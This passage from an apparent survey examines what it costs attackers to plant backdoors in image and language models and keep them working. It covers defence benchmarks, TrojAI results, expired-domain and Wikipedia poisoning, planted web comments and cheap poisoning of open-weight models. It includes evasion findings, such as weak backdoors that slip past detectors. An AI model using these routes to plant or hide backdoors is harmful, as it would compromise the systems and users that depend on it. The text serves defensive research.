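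The two gibberish experiments make a fairer comparison, because Souly and colleagues copied the attack from Zhang and colleagues. A million poisoned tokens were enough for the backdoor to have a measurable effect after post-training, about 2.4 times the 420,000 that were enough to plant it. The document formats, models and definitions of success still differed, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either. But it suggests that a simple behaviour that the training data never contradict may need little extra poison to survive post-training.

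The results of these studies are less connected than they may appear. Even Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as showing that backdoors survive fine-tuning and DPO, but that study didn't test whether they do. A direct test would use one behaviour and one trigger, vary the number of poisoned documents, and measure the success rate in the same way before and after post-training over several runs.

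### How a fixed count fits with the Lethal Dose Conjecture

Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, an attacker needs about N/n poisoned examples to beat the best possible defence, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples the best learner needs. That number grows with the dataset, but the near-constant count comes from ordinary training without a defence, so the two don't conflict.

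A defence based on voting benefits from a larger dataset in a way that ordinary training doesn't. The defender can split the data into more parts that are each still big enough to learn from, so the attacker has to corrupt more of them.

With their standard amounts of text, the smallest model in the 72-model experiment was trained on the equivalent of about 7 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the largest on 155 million. If n were 10,000, a value invented for this example, and the constant factor in the conjecture were 1, the best defence would force the attacker to poison about 700 documents for the smallest model and 15,500 for the largest. Without a defence, 250 are enough for either, so the defence would multiply the number of poisoned documents needed by about three for the smallest model and about 60 for the largest.

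The advantage disappears if the task is hard to learn. If n is 10 million, N/n is only about 15 for the largest model, so an attacker as capable as the conjecture assumes could succeed with very few documents whatever the defender did. Nobody knows the right value of n for a language model's response to a triggered prompt. Voting also isn't practical for large language models.

Post-training also doesn't compare parts of the pretraining data with each other, so there is no obvious reason why the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs to survive it should grow with N. In the agent experiments, larger models kept the backdoor more often with the same pretraining text and the same amount of poison. Hu and colleagues varied the amount of text in some runs, but they changed the model size at the same time, and their 250-document attacks failed every time. It is still unknown whether the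 number of poisoned documents needed stays constant or rises as pretraining datasets grow.

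## What surveys and benchmarks measure and leave out

The studies described so far use different datasets, attacks and defences, so their results can't be combined into one list of how much effort attackers need to keep backdoors working. Surveys and benchmarks apply the same measurements to many methods, but they mostly measure how well a defence stops a fixed attack. They rarely measure how much more effort an attacker would need to get past it.

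### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and recorded how each one tested its defence.

| What the papers tested or reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| The full ImageNet dataset | About 20% |
| An adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| How stealthy the attack was | 5% (9 papers) |
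| Running time | About 5% |

The paper's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, but its own count contradicts this. About 67% of the defence papers it counted at security conferences, and 55% at AI conferences, included such tests. The count doesn't measure how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences.

The two most common attacks in these papers date from 2017, and the newest of the top five is from 2021. Most triggers are visible, and clean-label attacks are rare.

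Papers usually poison 1% or 5% of the training images, which is 500 or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that 20 images were enough. Testing with much larger attacks favours defences that work better when there is more poison.

### What happened when the defences were re-tested

Abad and colleagues then re-tested 16 of the defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The work took more than 3,000 experiments and 170 days of computing.

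Several defences did well on MNIST. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which screens the training data, kept the attack success rate at about 1% or less and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model or didn't finish within ten hours. Three didn't finish, including PDB, a training-time defence that was among the best on the two smaller datasets.

Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100, however. The table shows the average ASR there after four of the defences, at each poisoning rate.

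| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention distillation | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises. That is true of the two methods that screen data, though part of the rise in their attack success rate is probably because attacks tend to work better with more poisoned data. The other two methods left a lower attack success rate at 20% poisoning than at 0.5%, much like the fine-tuning defences in BackdoorBench.

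Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings on every dataset, which they acknowledge probably understates what several of the defences can do. They also repeated one attack ten times on CIFAR-100, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, so a single run could easily put two defences in the wrong order.

### What a defence costs when there is no backdoor

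The last column of the table shows that a defence can ruin a model that nobody has attacked. Most papers would miss this, because they measure lost accuracy only on poisoned models.

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) run each defence on a poisoned model and on a twin trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poison. BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins' training data included up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000, too few to plant the backdoor. They call the accuracy the twin loses under the defence the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

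The table gives their results for a patch attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 seeds. SAU and I-BAU both train the model to unlearn the backdoor.

| Defence | Points lost by the poisoned model | Points lost by the twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
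| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Seven of the eight defences tested lowered the twin's score by 0.13 to 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33.2 points. ABL makes a network unlearn whatever it learns suspiciously early. Because the twin's training data contained almost no poison, ABL presumably made it unlearn ordinary images.

The poisoned models started out about two points less accurate than their twins, so the last column can't be read simply as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. If a defence brings both models to the same final accuracy, the poisoned one loses less because it started lower. Averaged over the seven defences, the poisoned models lose 0.36 points more than their twins and finish 2.42 points less accurate. Xu and colleagues publish both figures because they can't tell from the data how much of either comes from removing the backdoor.

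A low starting accuracy can even make a defence appear to cause no loss of accuracy. For three of its 16 attacks, BackdoorBench uses a training schedule that never lowers the learning rate, which leaves the models undertrained. Fine-tuning then improves them, so the benchmark records no loss from the defence. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for one of these attacks, the average effect of three defences on the twin went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. They also read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no lost accuracy depended on this undertraining.

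A defender who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If the probability is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − p) × c_clean + p × c_def

where c_clean is the twin's loss and c_def is the poisoned model's. Published comparisons in effect set p to 1, which makes SAU look cheaper than neural attention distillation, at 1.39 points against 2.10. Suppose instead that one model in 100 has a backdoor. The expected losses are then

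- Neural attention distillation: 0.99 × 0.33 + 0.01 × 2.10 = 0.35 points
- SAU: 0.99 × 2.70 + 0.01 × 1.39 = 2.69 points

SAU is the better choice only if more than about 77% of models have backdoors. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences that swap places in the ranking when p is below 0.24. They found no reliable swaps for the two other attacks they checked, so the published ranking may often be right even when the published figures are wrong.

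### Why the defender's costs matter to the attacker

In that example, a defender who runs SAU on 100 models loses 269 points of accuracy in total to clean one of them. Many defenders would rather risk a backdoor, or run SAU only on models that already look suspicious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor needs 50 poisoned images without a defence and 2,000 to survive one, or 40 times as many. If every defender uses the defence, the attacker has to supply 2,000. If only one in ten does, an attacker who supplies 50 still gets a working backdoor into nine models out of ten, so most attackers would never need the extra images.

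The computing and trusted data a defence requires can also discourage defenders. When Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning on models without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, but by only 0.28 points with 100%. A defender with little trusted data therefore has more reason to skip fine-pruning.

An attacker who builds the model can try to make its backdoor burdensome to remove. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* lists this as one of four goals for a malicious model builder, alongside a backdoor that works, a useful model and resistance to removal. The researchers tested two defences on language models with backdoors that slant their answers on chosen topics. Both defences weakened the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's ability or needed a lot of computing. One of them, CleanGen, needs a second,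 trusted model to check the suspect model's output during use.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, and later expanded it to include repairing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem.

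In a competition to repair backdoored language models, teams submitted methods that the organisers ran on models the teams hadn't seen. Each method's score was the share of the attack success rate (ASR) it removed multiplied by the share of the model's ability it kept. The winning entry still left an average ASR of 66% and had a recorded running time of 5.2 hours. Another entry cut the ASR to 41%, but the repaired models scored 25% on a test with four options per question, no better than guessing. Like BackdoorBench's rating, the score has no fixed limit on lost accuracy.

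Detection was more successful. The best detectors reconstructed the trigger, which takes a lot of computation. Statistical checks on the weights were much faster but worked less well on large models.

The main detection tests used only strong backdoors. In one round with language models, a model was included only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. Reese and colleagues later ran the detectors on models that had failed to qualify, to see whether an attacker could hide a backdoor by accepting a lower success rate.

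Weakening the backdoors made little difference to detection in a round on question answering. The weaker backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of attack success for which the original models had needed 0.75, yet the median fall in the detectors' AUC was less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors had perfect AUCs on the original models, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to chance. The sample is small, and these 12 models were training runs that fell short of the target. An attacker who deliberately aimed for a weak, well-hidden backdoor might do better.

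A smaller analysis of 40 language models did vary the amount of poison, between 1% and 2% of the training data. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect an active backdoor from a model's internal activity. How well the classifiers worked barely correlated with the amount of poison (0.05 or less) but correlated strongly with the format of the poisoned examples (more than 0.9). The classifiers learned from examples containing the real trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build them. Still, the result fits the experiments in which redesigning the poison had a much larger effect than adding more of it.

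### A competition with attackers on one side

Benchmarks usually fix the attack and let researchers improve the defence. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that also let teams improve the attack. Each attacking team trained 200 small digit classifiers with assigned triggers. Every backdoor needed an attack success rate above 97%, and the team whose models were hardest to detect won.

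| Backdoored models | Highest AUC among the organisers' detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard attack | 0.94 |
| Organisers' own evasive attack | 0.74 |
| Three best teams | 0.49 to 0.54 |

The attackers therefore escaped detection with almost no loss in success rate. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing some detectors below 0.5, where a defender could reverse the verdict. But one strong detector fell to chance level, even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted models.

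The organisers then used one of the three winning methods to make 1,000 new models, half of them with backdoors, and invited teams to detect which ones had them. Three existing detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60, while the two best new ones reached 1.00. One of the winning teams trained a classifier directly on the networks' weights, which requires labelled examples of similar backdoored models. A real defender facing a new attack is unlikely to have those examples.

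A low AUC against today's detectors may therefore not last, and an attacker whose model stays in use for years has to plan for better ones. The competition doesn't measure the resources evasion requires, though. Teams could train their models however they liked, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report the computing or poisoned data that each attack used.

### Figures that would make survival costs comparable

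To let readers compare survival costs, a study would need to publish:

- A sweep of poison counts: the ASR with and without the defence at several counts, along with the size of the dataset. The sweep should start below the point where the undefended attack works and go well past it.
- A fixed accuracy limit: the same maximum loss for every defence, such as two percentage points, together with the loss on a twin that was never poisoned and the amount of trusted data the defender used.
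- An adaptive attacker: results for the best attack the researchers could design against the defence. This should include a search for effective examples, because SAILS showed that randomly chosen poison can greatly understate the risk.
- Computing: the GPU-hours that both sides used, on named hardware, next to the time for ordinary training.
- Several seeds: repeated runs at every count, with the spread of results and the share of runs that reached the target ASR.

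A sweep of eight counts with five seeds each requires 40 poisoned models and five twins. At the speeds Lukas and Kerschbaum recorded for ResNet-18, training these 45 models would take roughly 20 to 225 GPU-hours for each attack, before running any defence. Many university groups could do this. Xu and colleagues used 118 GPU-hours to produce a table of twin losses covering seven attacks and eight defences.

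The same design needs far more compute for language models. Pretraining 45 models like the largest in the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues would take more than 76,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could avoid most of that by fine-tuning existing models, but they would learn little about poison in pretraining data.

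## Prices and incidents outside the laboratory

Most laboratory experiments start with the poisoned examples already in the training data. A real attacker first has to get them there, and the developer's ordinary checks may remove some of them. Researchers have priced a few ways of planting a backdoor, but most of those backdoors never faced a defence, so their prices don't include the cost of keeping them working under one.

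### Buying part of an image dataset

Publishers of very large image datasets usually release only a list of web addresses and captions, because sharing the images would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Developers download the images from the listed sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address.

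*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. The price per image rises as the attacker buys more, because the cheapest images are bought first.

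The table shows the minimum that $1,000 would have bought in each of five datasets. To estimate how often people still download these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each one and counted the requests those domains received. These counts are also minimums.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
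| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, since more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

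The attacker can replace the images but not the captions, so most of these images are useless for any particular attack. To test a realistic case, Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images with suitable captions, hosted on domains that cost $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model like CLIP on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

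Both attacks change the model's answer for one particular image without using a trigger, so they are closely related to backdoors but are not backdoors themselves. No filter or repair was used against them either, so the $1,000 covers only planting the attack.

The experiment shows that useful images can cost far more than random ones, up to about a dollar each. On CIFAR-10, the filter SPECTRE forced the attacker to use roughly six times as many images, which at that price would raise a $1,000 bill to about $6,000. Many attackers could afford that, although they might run out of suitable images to buy.

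### A check that blocks the purchase

Carlini and colleagues recommend a defence that blocks this route instead of making it more expensive. The publisher adds a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the developer discards every image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added the check as an option to the most popular download program, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

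The check throws away a lot of good data, because websites often resize or compress their images again. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Some developers will therefore leave it off, and attacking them still costs as little as before. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

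Hashes also can't detect poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed them. Archives of the whole web have no trusted original to compare against.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia is free to edit, so an attacker needs effort and accounts rather than money. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit that is online when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently.

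Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that a well-timed attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves. Their estimates account for volunteers undoing the changes but not for bans or limits on editing speed, which would probably stop an attacker long before they reached 6.5%. An attacker who needs only a few hundred articles has a much better chance of going unnoticed.

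They propose holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, so an attacker would need five times as many edits to get the same amount of poison through. They reported the problem to Wikipedia and suggested this remedy, along with saving the articles in random order.

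### Comments that have to get through filters

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of the text that language models learn from. In Dolma 3, an open training dataset, it accounts for 0.067% of the documents, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the dataset. Nearly all the rest comes from ordinary web pages, some of which let visitors leave comments.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether planted comments would get through the software that turns web pages into training data. They searched 181,857 archived pages for comments, replaced the comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the same kind of text extraction and filtering as Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites. The table shows their results applied to a million pages.

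| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of attempts therefore succeed. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, the number used to plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining experiments. Most of those pages have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need roughly 6,300, if the sites accepted the posts. Some sites probably have protections against automated posting that don't show in archived pages.

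However, comments are short. The poisoned ones averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the 250 gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, about 8,400 comments would have to survive, so the attacker would have to post more than 200,000.

Only 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, so the attacker has to poison about 18 times as many pages. But the filters are poor at separating poison from ordinary text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short poisoned comment is more likely to pass when the text around it is good.

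Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a separate test, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, so the 250-document result may not hold for developers who rewrite their data. But about two-thirds of the plausible false claims in the test survived rewriting.

Graf and colleagues found that the content of online advertisements doesn't appear in the extracted text, so this kind of attacker would plant nothing by buying advertising space.

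### Planted comments and fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would change a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with a fixed share of poison. The comments favoured one company over a competitor. This bias has no trigger, so the results apply to backdoors only indirectly.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference shrank from 19 points to 2.6. For the smallest model, a difference of 7.4 points remained. Larger models lost more of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for the command backdoor that survived post-training. This may be because the bias had no trigger, so clean conversations could counteract it.

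Poisoning 100 times as many tokens (0.1% instead of 0.001%) barely increased the small bias that remained in the largest model after fine-tuning, from 2.3 points to 2.6.

Of these studies of real data supplies, only this one follows poisoned data through both filtering and further training. But the filters and the training were ordinary steps in building a language model, and no defence against poisoning was in place.

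### Poisoned models for under $100

An attacker who publishes a finished model avoids data filters. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity researcher, poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. This cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, a Russian news report. Paxton-Fear first taught the model a new style of writing code, which it kept using even when told to stop. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. It did so for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

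An attacker who controls the training, as Paxton-Fear did, gains little from needing only a few poisoned examples. Antipov also doesn't mention a trigger, and a model that writes flawed code in every situation is easier to catch than one with a backdoor. He doesn't mention any scan, repair or further training either, so the $100 covers only planting the behaviour.

Other demonstrations were at least as cheap. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to backdoor a 7-billion-parameter model. The model worked normally as a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal login details. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU. Even at the 2017 peak price of $9 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost $4.50.

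In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security researcher used the same method, a small add-on to the weights, to plant a backdoor in five open-weight models with different designs. When a task involved the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, every model's output contained the malicious code. The models behaved normally on every other task in the test. These results give little evidence of how well the backdoors would withstand a purpose-built detector.

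These prices leave out the cost of attracting users or of breaking into a trusted publisher's account, and none of the demonstrations includes an estimate of either. People need a reason to choose a stranger's upload over the original, while a trusted publisher's account gives the attacker an audience at once.

### Microsoft's research on coding agents

In November 2026 Microsoft described Lazarus, an attack that needs no training. It makes an agent carry out the attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The attack changes fewer than ten neurons, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

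The attacker saves the cost of training, but Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can detect the attack by looking for unusual edits in the weights. An attacker who knew about this check might spread the change over more weights, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did in the attack of theirs that was hardest to detect, but would then need more computing power.

Two days later, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) used in post-training can make coding agents run malicious commands. An attacker who controls only the data can use a poisoned dataset. Poisoning a checkpoint requires control of the training, but it lets the attacker test the backdoor against known defences before uploading it. The existence of these two routes doesn't show how much extra poisoned data or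 computing an attacker needs for either kind of backdoor to survive a defence.

### What repositories scan for

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, scans model files for code that runs when somebody opens them. This code is ordinary malware, and finding it doesn't require understanding what the model has learned. A learned backdoor is stored among the model's billions of numbers, so the same scan won't find it.

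Statistics about malicious models often don't separate malicious code from learned backdoors. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, which is about backdoors in learned behaviour, cites a count by the security company JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. That is less than 0.04%, and it doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their learned behaviour.

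Datasets may get even less scrutiny. In Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up*, an anonymous writer claims to have uploaded 1,000 clean programming examples and 50 poisoned ones in October 2025. By the writer's count, people downloaded the dataset 2,400 times over the next six months. Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of a report but had no way to warn the people who had downloaded it. The writer says that the site checks model files for dangerous code but doesn't check what a dataset would teach a model.

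The story is hard to check, since the dataset's page is gone and the article illustrates it with an AI-generated mock-up. If it is true, it would show that 50 poisoned examples can stay in a public repository for half a year, but not that they can survive a developer's filters or training, because nobody knows whether anyone trained a model on the downloaded data.

Scanners for learned backdoors are at an earlier stage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies properties that backdoored language models share and presents them as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models. Less is known about what companies look for in their own training data. Graf and colleagues used an open set of filters, and they note that large laboratories may collect and filter text differently.

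### Whether open weights help the defender

The security company Semgrep has argued that nobody can properly inspect a model's weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that every existing detection method needs some access to the model, so publishing the weights makes detection easier. As an example, it cites Anthropic's probes, which read a model's internal activity and distinguished the company's own sleeper agents from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

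That result is encouraging, but Anthropic had built those backdoors itself and hadn't designed them to evade the probes. An attacker who expects probes would test the backdoor against them first. If the model's weights are open, that attacker has the same access to the model as the defender.

flyingpenguin makes a more practical point about altered copies. If somebody poisons a popular model and uploads the result, the new file has a different hash. A company that accepts only files with the original publisher's hash or signature never installs it, however well the backdoor is hidden. This would defeat most of the cheap demonstrations, since all of them changed a model that already existed. It doesn't help if the original publisher trained on poisoned data, or if the company deliberately downloads a modified version because it does something the original can't.

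### Why a lack of cases is weak evidence

None of these demonstrations and reports is a confirmed case of a learned backdoor surviving a serious defence in a model that people use, and most are not cases of a backdoor in use.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought expired domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M, and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public record, up to August 2026, of the full scenario it describes, in which a hidden rule spreads to many agents and a later trigger makes them destroy data. That scenario requires several steps to succeed together, so a simpler backdoor could exist without matching it.

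A successful backdoor is also likely to go unreported. When the trigger appears, a victim may see only insecure code that looks like an ordinary mistake. Tracing the mistake to the model's weights, and from there to a few hundred documents in a huge training set, would be very hard, and a company that managed it might prefer not to tell anyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 models in use have backdoors and that each has a 5% chance of public exposure in a given year. The chance of a year without any reports is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so such a year would be unsurprising. With 200 backdoored models, it would be extremely unlikely. The absence of reports is therefore evidence against backdoors being both very common and reasonably easy to expose.

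Attackers may also have easier ways to get what they want. Malicious code hidden in a model file runs as soon as somebody opens the file, so the attacker doesn't need to train anything. Influencing a chatbot can be easier still. Schneier (2026) describes in *Poisoning AI Training Data* how Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated invented claims about hot-dog-eating journalists within 24 hours of the claims appearing on a web page. That is too fast for retraining, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search. An attacker who can do this has little reason to build a backdoor, even if the defences against backdoors are weak.
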